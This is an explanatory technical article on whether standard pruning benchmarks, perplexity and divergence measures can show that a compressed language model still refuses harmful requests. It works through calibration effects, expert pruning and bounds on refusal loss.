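# Whether pruning benchmarks can show that refusals and other rare behaviours survive model compression

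## What pruning does and what its benchmarks measure

A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, which are numbers set during training so that the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Running the model takes a lot of memory to hold the weights and a lot of computation to process each token. Pruning makes a trained network smaller or faster by deleting part of it. Quantization, the other common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually accept a pruned network if its scores on some standard tests are very close to those of the original, called the dense model.

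Pruning benchmarks seldom test behaviour that a model rarely shows, such as refusal. Developers train chat models to decline certain harmful requests, but these requests are a small part of ordinary use. Whether a good score is evidence that refusals survived depends on what pruning removes and what the benchmarks measure.

### Weights, layers and experts

Pruning a network means choosing a kind of piece to delete, scoring each piece, and deleting those with the lowest scores. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) call the kind of piece the pruning unit and the score the saliency score.

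Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, and the share of weights at zero is called the sparsity. Ordinary hardware still multiplies by scattered zeros, so they save less computation than the sparsity suggests. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) lists unreliable speed-ups and the need for special software among the drawbacks. One compromise is to keep a fixed number of weights in every short run, such as two in every four, a pattern that some chips can exploit. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values and needs no data. SparseGPT runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Wanda multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it on the calibration data, deletes the weights with the lowest products and leaves the others unchanged.

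Layer pruning removes much larger pieces. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes its signal through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the input it received: x<sub>l+1</sub> = x<sub>l</sub> + f<sub>l</sub>(x<sub>l</sub>). An engineer can therefore delete f<sub>l</sub>. The signal then passes through unchanged, x<sub>l+1</sub> = x<sub>l</sub>, and the network still runs with fewer steps. Related methods remove half a layer, single attention heads (the parts that relate one token to others), or rows and columns of the weight matrices. All of these methods reduce memory use and computing time on ordinary hardware, but they also remove whatever the deleted piece did on rare inputs.

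In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *MoNE* (2025) defines expert pruning as deleting individual experts from each layer. In *MiniMax-M2-REAP-162B-A10B*, the chip company Cerebras reduced each layer from 256 experts to 180. This cuts memory by 30%, but the computation per token stays about the same because the router still picks eight experts for each token.

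How does one find a dispensable expert? Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to gpt-oss Acceleration*, ran text through each layer with and without expert i, and took the average squared difference between the two outputs:

score<sub>i</sub> = E<sub>x</sub>[MSE(f(x), f<sup>(i)</sup>(x))]

Here f is the full layer, f<sup>(i)</sup> is the layer without the expert, and x is the layer's input. Because the score is averaged over the calibration data, an expert that the layer rarely uses on that data will tend to score low, even if it matters a lot for the few inputs that require it. Bercovich and colleagues found the choice of data "very important" for ranking experts correctly, and their data came from the dense model's own answers.

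After large cuts, a model often needs further training to repair the damage, and this healing can be substantial. Bercovich and colleagues trained their pruned model on 84 billion tokens to imitate its parent, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. *SlimMoE* (2025) describes 400 billion tokens of further pre-training for two compressed Microsoft models, whose chat versions then went through instruction training. Cerebras skips healing and advertises its models as ready to use straight after pruning. Healing can also strengthen or weaken refusals, so the model to test is the one that users will get.

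### The usual acceptance checks

*Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) describes the checks a compressed model commonly has to pass: its perplexity must be close to the original's, its accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU must fall inside a confidence interval, and its internal outputs must resemble the original's.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N tokens is L = −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>, and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Kennedy and Kennedy give about 1.15 times the dense model's perplexity as the standard limit, which allows the average loss to rise by ln 1.15, or about 0.14. They measured perplexity on 40 passages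 of 1,024 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Kennedy and Kennedy used 513 of them, nine per subject, and took the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model did not have to write anything. A confidence interval around an accuracy of 60% on 513 questions is about four percentage points wide on each side, so a model could have a real loss of three points and still pass. A shorter test would have a wider interval, which would make this safety check even easier to pass.

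To compare internal outputs, the tester feeds random numbers into matching parts of the two networks and computes how similar the results are, using either the angle between them or a related statistic called centered kernel alignment. This needs no data, so the measurement includes no harmful requests.

The benchmarks are still useful for detecting severe damage from pruning. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 44.6% on MMLU when one variant of expert pruning kept three quarters of the experts, and 26.3% when it kept half. Guessing would score 25%, so the second result is enough to reject that model without a refusal test.

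von Rad, Cao and Geiger observe in *UNICOMP* that much compression research relies on WikiText perplexity and on knowledge tests such as MMLU and ARC. They conclude from their own, broader comparison that retained performance does not indicate preserved safety. Kennedy and Kennedy likewise write that passing the usual checks does not "certify" the safety of models that carry out tasks. However, most of the models that passed and then misbehaved in their experiment had been compressed by a method other than pruning.

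### Measuring refusals

A refusal occurs when a model declines a harmful request, such as a request to write a fake bank text message asking a customer for their PIN. The refusal rate is the share of such harmful requests that the model declines.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. For example, a model might decline to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process on a computer because the question contains the word "kill". Evaluators have to measure this rate alongside the refusal rate, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

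The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model does not decline, according to the study's scoring rule. If the first user asks for the bank message again, this time as a line in a play, and the model writes it, the attack has succeeded. Thirty successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 15%. Some studies use the term even for plain harmful requests with no trick in them.

Scoring rules can be unreliable when the model is badly damaged. Xu and colleagues measured toxicity, which is a different property from refusal, and found that it fell almost to zero in a heavily pruned model whose output was "not even language". A refusal test that only searches for apologies would make the opposite error and count gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no apology.

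Combining the measures into one safety score also loses information. von Rad and colleagues measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal), refusal of plain misuse, and "exaggerated safety", their term for over-refusal. They divide each result by the dense model's and average the ratios. A hypothetical pruned model that has become more willing to answer might keep 80% of the dense model's misuse refusals, do 20% better on harmless requests, and resist jailbreaks as before. Its safety score would be (0.8 + 1.2 + 1.0)/3, or 100%, the value for full retention, which is a good reason to ask for the separate figures.

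### What developers of pruned models report

Developers publish benchmark results in technical reports and on model cards, the pages that accompany a download. NVIDIA released Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which it pruned from a 12-billion-parameter model, in August 2025. Cerebras has a collection of models with experts removed, with some entries dating from October 2025. The collection includes the MiniMax model and *Qwen3-Coder-REAP-25B-A3B*, a programming model. NVIDIA released *gpt-oss-puzzle-88B*, which Bercovich and colleagues derived from OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B, in March 2026.

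| Model | Results from | Size of the cut | Benchmarks in the results table | Refusal test in that table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | NVIDIA | 12 to 9 billion parameters | AIME25, MATH500, GPQA, LiveCodeBench, BFCL v3, IFEval, HLE, RULER | None |
| Qwen3-Coder-REAP-25B-A3B | Cerebras | 128 to 103 experts per layer | HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench, BFCL-v3, τ²-bench | None |
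| MiniMax-M2-REAP-162B-A10B | Cerebras | 256 to 180 experts per layer | HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP, MBPP+, AIME25, MATH-500, τ²-bench, BFCLv3 | None |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | Bercovich and colleagues | 25% of experts | MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, HLE, AA-LCR, AIME25, IFBench, SciCode, RULER | None |

The benchmarks cover competition mathematics, programming, exam questions, tool use, long documents and following precise instructions. None of them tests how a model responds to harmful requests.

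The tables are decent evidence about ability, with some caveats. On its Qwen3-Coder card, Cerebras reports that pruning raised the HumanEval score from 92.1 to 94.5 and lowered the BFCL-v3 score from 63.2 to 62.2. The MiniMax model falls from 76.7 to 73.3 on AIME25, but the exam has only thirty problems, so the gap amounts to one problem. Cerebras writes that this model retains "all core functionalities", and names code generation, mathematics and reasoning, and tool calling, but not refusal. The calibration sets on the Qwen3-Coder card consist of code, function calls and the records of software agents at work, so they don't suggest any special care for refusal either.

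NVIDIA's table for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 compares the model with Qwen3-8B, a competitor of similar size. This helps buyers choose between the two, but it doesn't show how pruning changed the model because the table omits the unpruned parent. Bercovich and colleagues compare a pruned model with its parent and report that it reached 100.8% of the parent's average accuracy at the highest reasoning setting. Within that average, the score on one long-document test, AA-LCR, fell from 46.75 to 40.75, while the score on another, RULER, rose from 45.82 to 56.02.

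Developers may run tests that they leave out of their results tables. NVIDIA's puzzle-88B card refers readers to separate notes on safety and security, and lists safety among the subjects of the data used for healing. *Safety and Security*, a note of this kind from NVIDIA's model catalogue, names datasets that the company used to evaluate content safety, but gives no scores for them. For the unpruned parent, OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* discusses "safety refusals" and warns that some developers will need to add safeguards. But testing only the parent does not show how the pruned version behaves. Someone deciding whether to deploy the pruned version needs the same measurement on both models, which these results tables do not provide.

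People who prune a model themselves may have even less evidence to rely on. *REAP expert pruning*, a worked example from vLLM, a widely used project for running language models, removes 25% and 50% of the experts from two models, calibrates on 512 chat samples, and evaluates the results on a single set of school mathematics problems. That is enough to show that the software works, but a reader who used the example as a template for releasing a model would learn nothing about refusals.

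### What a certificate would have to contain

To certify that pruning has preserved something, a tester must name the behaviour, the population of inputs, the loss that is tolerable and the level of confidence. For refusals, let R<sub>dense</sub> and R<sub>pruned</sub> be the refusal rates of the two models over a population of harmful requests. The claim then reads:

R<sub>dense</sub> − R<sub>pruned</sub> ≤ δ, with confidence 1 − α

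For example, a bank might require 95% confidence that the pruned model's refusal rate on English requests for fraudulent messages is at most two percentage points below the dense model's. Here δ is 0.02 and α is 0.05. The tester should fix δ before seeing any results, because anyone who already knows the observed loss will be tempted to call it acceptable.

The perplexity check fits the same form. The behaviour is next-token prediction, the population is text like the Wikipedia articles in the sample, and the tolerated loss is a 1.15-fold increase in perplexity. Often nobody states a confidence level. With one added, the check could certify that the model still predicts encyclopaedia prose about as well as before, but it would not measure refusals.

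People often conflate three claims about a pruned model: that its average ability is intact, that it still refuses the requests in a particular test set, and that it will still refuse in use. The published tables support the first claim, at least for the abilities they cover. Supporting the second requires giving the same harmful requests to the original and pruned models and scoring the answers by the same rule. More MMLU questions would not help, because they do not test refusal.

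The claim about use is harder to support, since real users write in other languages, hold long conversations, and reword requests that the model has declined. A fixed list of single English prompts includes none of these cases. A longer list would give a more precise refusal rate for single English prompts, but it would not show whether the model still refuses when a user rewords a request for the third time.

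## How much damage a small average loss can hide

Perplexity comes from a loss averaged over every token of a test text, so damage to a behaviour counts only in proportion to how often that behaviour occurs in the text. Suppose a behaviour makes up a share p of the tokens. Pruning raises the loss by r nats per token on that share and by s nats per token on everything else (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one). The average rise is then

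d = p·r + (1 − p)·s

If pruning does not change the loss on the rest of the text, s is zero and r = d/p. A tester who sees only the average rise d therefore cannot rule out a rise of d/p on the rare part. The actual rise may be much smaller, because pruning usually increases the loss on the other text too. It can also be larger if healing has improved the model on ordinary text, making s negative.

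If refusals make up one token in 1,000, and pruning raises the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats but leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. The probability of each refusal token falls by a factor of e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, so a token that had 90% probability in the dense model now has 0.6%. Perplexity rises by a factor of only 1.005, for example from 8 to 8.04, while the usual limit is a factor of 1.15. That limit allows the average loss to rise by 0.14 nats, which could be a rise of 140 nats on each refusal token. A rise of 140 nats divides a probability by a number with more than 60 digits, so in practice the limit does not constrain the damage to refusals.

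| Share of test tokens in refusals | Average rise if those tokens lose 5 nats each | Perplexity ratio | Rise on refusals that a 1.15 limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 nats | 1.65 | 1.4 nats |
| 1% | 0.05 nats | 1.05 | 14 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.005 nats | 1.005 | 140 nats |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No limit |

The last row is the realistic one for WikiText, since encyclopaedia articles don't contain refusals. With p = 0, a perfect perplexity score is compatible with any refusal rate. Refusals would have to make up about 2.8% of the test text for a loss of 5 nats per token on them to exceed the limit.

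Adding refusals to the test text is of limited help, because the first word or two of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. If the dense model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time and the pruned model does so 5% of the time, the loss on the opening token rises by ln 19, or 2.9 nats. But a perplexity test feeds the model the written refusal word by word, and both models find the words after the opening easy to predict. Over a refusal of 25 tokens, the average rise is only 0.12 nats. The pruned model would therefore pass the 1.15 limit on a text made up entirely of refusals, yet still comply with 95% of the harmful requests. A check that uses loss on refusals should measure the opening tokens separately.

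### Changes that cancel

Accuracy is also an average, so it can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose the dense model gets 600 of 1,000 test questions right. After pruning, 80 of those answers become wrong and 80 of the other 400 become right. Accuracy is still 60%, but 160 answers, or 16% of the test, have changed.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced this count for compressed large language models and called the changed answers flips. They counted only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their MMLU figures by about 43%. They compressed five chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and two from the Yi family, with six quantization schemes at 8 or 4 bits, and compared each result with its 16-bit original on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Accuracy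 mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original, but flips reached 13.6%. One 8-bit scheme changed at most 1.4% of the MMLU answers in any of the five models, so compression does not always cause many flips.

In one of their cases, a 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost 0.14 points on MMLU while 6.49% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, which means that about 3.3% of all answers turned wrong and 3.2% turned right. These changes nearly cancelled out, even though each question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's most probable option and the next most probable. In the uncompressed model, this gap averaged 0.72 on questions it got right and 0.44 on those it got wrong. A small disturbance reverses a narrow gap more easily, and 14.4% of the wrong answers changed,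 against 6.1% of the right ones. Nearly half of the wrong answers that changed became correct, more than the one in three expected by chance, because the correct option had often been close in probability to the one chosen.

The same study has less evidence on pruning, from fewer models and tasks, but it supports the same conclusion. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly, although accuracy did not fall at first. Wanda gave similar results as sparsity increased. SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, produced many flips even at very low sparsity.

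To see whether such changes matter to users, Dutta and colleagues tested the quantized models on 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 scoring the answers out of ten. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 7.43 before compression. All six compressed versions scored lower, between 6.80 and 7.23, though none had lost more than 0.8 points on MMLU. Some compressed versions of the 13-billion model scored about 0.3 higher than the original, which the researchers attributed to noise in the judging. Noise of that size could also account for some of the 70-billion model's losses, but it is a less convincing explanation for all six versions scoring lower. None of these tests counted refusals, and Dutta and colleagues describe flips as "only a warning" that two models behave differently.

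A high initial refusal rate leaves much less room for this kind of cancellation. If the dense model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, only 20 responses can change to refusals. A pruned model with the same refusal rate can therefore have lost at most 20 refusals and gained as many new ones. This is one advantage of measuring refusals directly instead of tracking changes on an exam.

Gains and losses can cancel in perplexity as well. On WikiText-2, Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in each token's log-probability after quantization and found the changes spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero. They illustrated the danger by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. No real model could produce so extreme a result,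 because its probabilities have to add up to one, and rescaling the noisy values to meet that requirement would have raised perplexity. The researchers offer the noise as an analogy and say that it may not represent compression accurately.

Whether improvements can cancel out damage in the average loss also depends on where the test text comes from. If the text is sampled from the dense model, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence from the dense model to the pruned one, which is never negative. So when a tester measures the pruned model's loss on the dense model's own refusals, improvements cannot, in expectation, offset the damage, although easy tokens still dilute it.

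### Measuring the distance between two models

Benchmarks compare each model with a set of correct answers. One can instead compare the two models with each other, by giving both the same text and looking at the probabilities they assign to the next token at every position. If the dense model gives token v the probability P(v) and the pruned model gives it Q(v), the two usual measures at that position are

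TV = ½ Σ<sub>v</sub> |P(v) − Q(v)|

KL = Σ<sub>v</sub> P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

Suppose the dense model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pruned model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The total variation is 0.1, because a tenth of the probability has moved. The KL divergence is 0.027 nats, which is harder to interpret.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures how many decisions flip at a given distance. A flip is a position at which the model's most probable next token changes. The study used 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. About a quarter of the copies were pruned, by magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT or layer removal. Most of the others were quantized, and some had random noise added to their weights. The texts were school mathematics, exam questions,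 Wikipedia material and a partly Portuguese mixture.

The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29, so an average total variation of 0.03 means that roughly 3% of token choices have changed. Felicio then preregistered predictions for a new set of programming texts, and the ratio held for all eight models tested. It held less well in a second preregistered test on three new models, falling to 0.91 on code for one of them. Felicio treats the near-one ratio as a regularity in how current compression methods disturb a model, because total variation does not guarantee it.

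Converting KL to a flip rate takes a different factor for every model and text. For small changes the flip rate grows with the square root of KL, but the factor in front of the square root varied fourfold across the study because KL is averaged over tokens. For example, one copy might have a KL of 0.01 nats at every token, and another might have 1 nat at one token in 100 and zero elsewhere. Both would have a published KL of 0.01 nats. At a single token, total variation is typically about 0.47 times the square root of KL in Felicio's data, so average total variation would be about 0.047 for the first copy and 0.005 for the second. The first copy would therefore have changed about ten times as many decisions.

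This matters for anyone who compares figures from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller distance:

| What was compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

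KL divergence is a good way to rank compressed versions of a model within one report, but using it to compare versions across reports leads to the wrong choice in about 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

However, neither average reliably reveals damage to a rare behaviour. Total variation at a token cannot exceed 1, so if refusals make up a share p of the text, destroying them completely adds at most p to the average. At p = 0.001, that is at most 0.001, which a tester would hardly notice. The copy with damage at one token in 100 better represents a model that has lost its refusals and kept everything else, yet it looks nearly undamaged when measured by total variation.

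The number of changed decisions also doesn't measure how much harm the changes do. One changed token may only replace "cannot" with "can't", while another may open an answer with "Sure" instead of a refusal. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in two ways that gave the same KL of 0.10 nats on school mathematics and almost the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered the model's accuracy on those problems by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8 points. Equal KL can accompany very different results even on the task where it is measured, so equal KL on Wikipedia is weak evidence about refusals.

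The limit of d/p is a worst case, in which all the damage falls on the rare behaviour. Real pruning might spread its damage more evenly. Felicio found some support for this, since most of the methods disturbed the gap between the two most likely tokens about as much as random noise of the same overall size would have. If that were also true on harmful requests, a small distance on ordinary text would be real evidence that refusals had mostly survived.

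But none of the texts in the study were harmful requests, and one of its results suggests that damage depends on the data used to guide the compression. When Felicio recalibrated four methods (SparseGPT, Wanda and two quantization methods) on Python files, their KL on programming tasks fell by a median of 28%. A behaviour missing from the calibration data may therefore suffer more damage than average. The study also didn't test expert pruning. Whether compression damages refusals more than other behaviours has to be measured, and direct tests have found models that kept their general quality but lost refusals.

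### A bound on lost refusals

Total variation is much more useful when the tester measures it on the right text. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, use an equivalent definition of it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let P<sub>x</sub> and Q<sub>x</sub> be the dense and pruned models' distributions over whole responses to a prompt x. A refusal is one such event, so its probability cannot differ between the models by more than TV(P<sub>x</sub>, Q<sub>x</sub>), whatever rule the scorer uses to recognise refusals.

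There are far too many possible responses to add up that distance directly, but one can bound it token by token. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, proved the inequality while developing a training method. Combined with the definition above, it gives

|R<sub>dense</sub>(x) − R<sub>pruned</sub>(x)| ≤ TV(P<sub>x</sub>, Q<sub>x</sub>) ≤ E<sub>y∼P<sub>x</sub></sub>[Σ<sub>t</sub> TV<sub>t</sub>]

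Here R(x) is the probability of refusing prompt x. The dense model writes a response y, and TV<sub>t</sub> is the total variation distance between the models' next-token probabilities at position t of y.

In the proof, the dense model writes the first t tokens of a response and the pruned model writes the rest. Reducing t by one changes which model chooses a single token, so the probability of any outcome changes by at most the expected total variation distance between the two models at that token. Reducing t from the full length of the response to zero replaces the dense model with the pruned model entirely, so the total change is at most the sum of these expected distances. Since the dense model always writes the tokens before the switch, the tester needs to measure the distances only along the dense model's responses.

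Suppose the expected total variation is 0.004 per token and the responses are 25 tokens long. The sum is 0.1, so the refusal probability changes by at most 10 percentage points. If the dense model declined to write the fake bank message 98% of the time, the pruned model would decline at least 88% of the time. Averaging the bound over a population of harmful prompts gives a guaranteed limit on the change in their overall refusal rate, apart from sampling error in estimating the average. However, a pruned model could stop refusing one in ten of those prompts entirely and still stay within an average limit of 10 points.

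Total variation has to be measured on harmful prompts, because the bound uses only the text that follows the prompt in question. Two models could assign identical probabilities to the text of every Wikipedia article and still give completely different responses to a request for a fake bank message. In that case, a total variation of 0.004 on WikiText would be accurate but would not limit how much refusals could change.

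Response length is a more practical problem. At 0.004 per token, a 300-token response gives a sum of 1.2, and the resulting limit of 120 points excludes nothing, because a rate cannot change by more than 100 points. If the scorer judges refusal from the first 25 tokens, the sum includes only those tokens, but the result then covers only how responses begin. A model that apologises and then supplies the message would count as having refused.

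A distance of 0.004 is also not typical for a pruned model. Most of the pruned copies in Felicio's study had an average KL above 0.1 nats. By the study's conversion factors, that corresponds to flips at roughly 4 to 18% of tokens and a total variation of about the same size. Summed over 25 tokens, the total variation would be around 1 or more. Refusals may be more predictable than ordinary text, and their distances smaller, but a tester would have to measure that. For now, the bound looks more promising for mild quantization than for heavy pruning.

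KL sometimes gives a tighter limit. Price and colleagues note that the KL divergence between two models' whole responses is exactly the sum of the expected per-token divergences. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits total variation to at most √(KL/2). With 0.0001 nats at each of 25 tokens, the whole-response KL is 0.0025, so the refusal probability changes by at most √0.00125, or 3.5 points. At 0.0009 nats per token, the median Felicio measured for simple rounding to 8 bits, the limit would be about 11 points. At 0.1 nats per token, it exceeds 100 points and is again useless.

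This approach fails if the pruned model gives zero probability to a token that the dense model could produce, because KL is then infinite. This happens easily in practice because many systems sample only from the 20 or so most probable tokens, and those tokens will often differ between two models.

Price and colleagues also give a method for directly estimating the total variation distance between the two models' whole responses, which avoids the looseness of a bound summed over tokens. The tester samples responses from the dense model and computes the probability of each complete response y under the dense model, P(y), and the pruned model, Q(y). A response contributes 1 − Q(y)/P(y) if the pruned model assigns it a lower probability, and zero otherwise. For example, a response that keeps 90% of its original probability contributes 0.1. The average contribution is an unbiased estimate of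 the distance. The method needs token probabilities from both models, which anyone with the weights can compute.

Even an exact distance can be large when refusals haven't changed. If the dense model always answers a harmful prompt with "I cannot help with that" and the pruned model always answers "I can't help with that", the total variation on that prompt is 1 but the refusal rate is the same. So a small distance on harmful prompts is good evidence that refusals survived, while a large one is only a reason to read the responses. The distance also covers more than a count of refusals does, because it limits how much any other property of the responses to those prompts can have changed, including properties nobody thought to score.

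### Greedy decoding and near ties

These bounds assume that the system samples each token from the model's unmodified probabilities (temperature 1). Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so a tiny change in probability can reverse the outcome.

Suppose the dense model assigns a probability of 50.1% to a first token that leads to a refusal and 49.9% to "Sure", and pruning swaps the two figures. The total variation distance between the two models at that token is 0.002. Under sampling, the refusal probability falls by 0.2 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, it falls from 100% to 0%.

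Felicio proves that pruning can change the dense model's top token only if the total variation between the two models' next-token distributions is at least g/2, where g is the probability gap between the dense model's two leading tokens. If the dense model puts 95% on the refusal and 3% on "Sure", the gap is 0.92, so changing the opening would take a total variation of at least 0.46. Under greedy decoding, it therefore takes a larger change to overturn a confident refusal than a hesitant one. It also follows that if the total variation stays below g/2 at every position of the dense model's greedy response, the pruned model will write exactly the same response.

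Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between token probabilities. If the dense model splits two tokens 55 to 45 and the pruned model splits them 45 to 55, the total variation distance between them is 0.1 at temperature 1 and about 0.76 at temperature 0.1. The bound on refusals still holds at lower temperatures if the tester computes the distances from the temperature-adjusted probabilities. In the greedy limit, each token's distance becomes 0 or 1, so a single token on which the models' top choices differ raises the bound to 100 points.

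Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds the scores behind the probabilities so coarsely that two tokens can tie exactly for first place. In Felicio's data, this happened in a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps, and in 6.21% for one combination of model and text. Price and colleagues found that the computed probabilities can shift slightly when a server processes a request alongside other people's requests. Such a shift can break a tie, so even the unpruned model may refuse a borderline request on one run and comply on the next. A tester using greedy decoding can run the unpruned model twice on the same prompts to see how many refusals change without pruning.

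## Which behaviours pruning damages first

How close a pruned model comes to the worst case of d/p depends on which behaviours the pruning damages. The experiments suggest that how firmly a behaviour is established in the model often matters more than how rarely the model uses it, although there is a simple argument that pruning guided by calibration data will damage rare behaviours most.

### How calibration can discard a rare behaviour

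Wanda scores the weight W<sub>ij</sub>, which carries input j to output i, as

S<sub>ij</sub> = |W<sub>ij</sub>| · ‖X<sub>j</sub>‖, where ‖X<sub>j</sub>‖ = √(Σ<sub>t</sub> x<sub>tj</sub>²)

Here x<sub>tj</sub> is the value of input j at token t of the calibration text. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) computed the norms on 128 segments of 512 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each output.

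For example, two weights might feed the same output. The first is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 10, so Wanda gives it a score of 5. The second is 2.0, but its input has a norm of only 0.5, because that input is active only on harmful requests and the calibration text has hardly any, so its score is 1. If one of them has to go, Wanda removes the second, while magnitude pruning would keep it because it is the larger weight.

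The norm is calculated over all 65,536 tokens, so it combines how strongly an input acts with how often. Suppose the second input is 0.5 at a single token and zero elsewhere. At that token, its weight adds 1.0 to the output. The first input has a norm of 10, so its typical value is only 10/√65,536, or about 0.04, and its weight typically adds 0.02. Wanda keeps the first weight, despite its far smaller effect, because it has that effect across all the tokens. This is the right choice if the goal is a low average error.

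Adding a little calibration text that triggers the rare behaviour would change the result. The norm grows with the square root of the number of active tokens, so 25 such tokens would give the second weight the same score as the first, and a 26th would keep it from being pruned. But someone has to know in advance which behaviours to include. Real inputs are also seldom this specialised. An input that is active on harmful requests will usually be active on some ordinary text too, which then protects its weights from pruning.

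Going back to magnitude pruning is no solution. When Wang and Bagci set half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to zero, perplexity rose by 30% under Wanda and more than a hundredfold under magnitude pruning.

A more direct remedy is to exempt from pruning the parts of the model that refusals need. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) does this whenever a prompt looks adversarial. On a set of jailbreak prompts, with a pruning ratio of 0.3, all three models compared refused more often with the exemption than without it. The reported refusal rates were up to 50% higher for the same amount of computation. So without the exemption, the method was removing something that refusals depended on.

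### Rarely used experts

The same risk is easier to see in expert pruning, because one can count how often the router picks each expert. The simplest method deletes the experts with the lowest counts on the calibration text. According to *FN-Prune* (2026), these counts predict the damage from removal well enough that quality declines smoothly at moderate cuts. *PRIME* (2026) merges little-used experts into busier ones, and keeping 72 experts instead of 96 raised the minimum use an expert needed to stay. An expert with a rare purpose can therefore survive a mild cut but be lost in a deeper one.

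How often an expert is used is a poor guide to whether it should be pruned when the cut is large. *REAP the Experts* (2025) removed half the experts from GLM-4.5-Air, and the model averaged 0.308 on the benchmarks when the experts were chosen by frequency, compared with 0.515 when they were chosen by REAP score. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes that score as a combination of the router's weight for an expert and the size of the expert's output.

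Whether a score of this kind protects a rare expert depends on how it averages. Suppose expert A handles 10% of tokens with a typical output of size 1, and expert B handles 0.1% of tokens with a typical output of size 20. If the score averages over all tokens, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.02, so pruning removes B first. If it averages only over the tokens each expert receives, A gets 1 and B gets 20, so pruning removes A first. But if B is active only on harmful requests and the calibration text contains none, B has no outputs to average, and the choice of formula makes no difference.

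*Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) measured how much the calibration text matters. It pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with REAP four times at a ratio of 0.30, changing only the calibration text, and then quantized each result the same way.

| Calibration text | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU-R (exam questions) | HumanEval (programming) | MBPP (programming) |
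|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official mixture | 0.883 | 0.811 | 0.713 | 0.148 |
| C4 web pages | 0.898 | 0.827 | 0.281 | 0.524 |
| Code only | 0.891 | 0.796 | 0.665 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics only | 0.896 | 0.804 | 0.720 | 0.264 |

Changing the calibration text barely moves the first two columns, school mathematics and exam questions, but it moves HumanEval by 44 points. Someone who relied only on those two common acceptance tests would pick the C4 version, which is the best on both and by far the worst on HumanEval. The C4 version is also the best on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, so its HumanEval score is not enough to conclude that web text erased the ability to program. The model may have lost something narrower, such as the expected form of the answer.

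Pruning can cause losses narrower than any benchmark measures. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) gives the example of a graduate-level electrostatics problem. Both the unpruned model and the one pruned with REAP set up the method correctly, but the pruned model missed a factor of ½ in the energy of an induced charge and chose the wrong formula.

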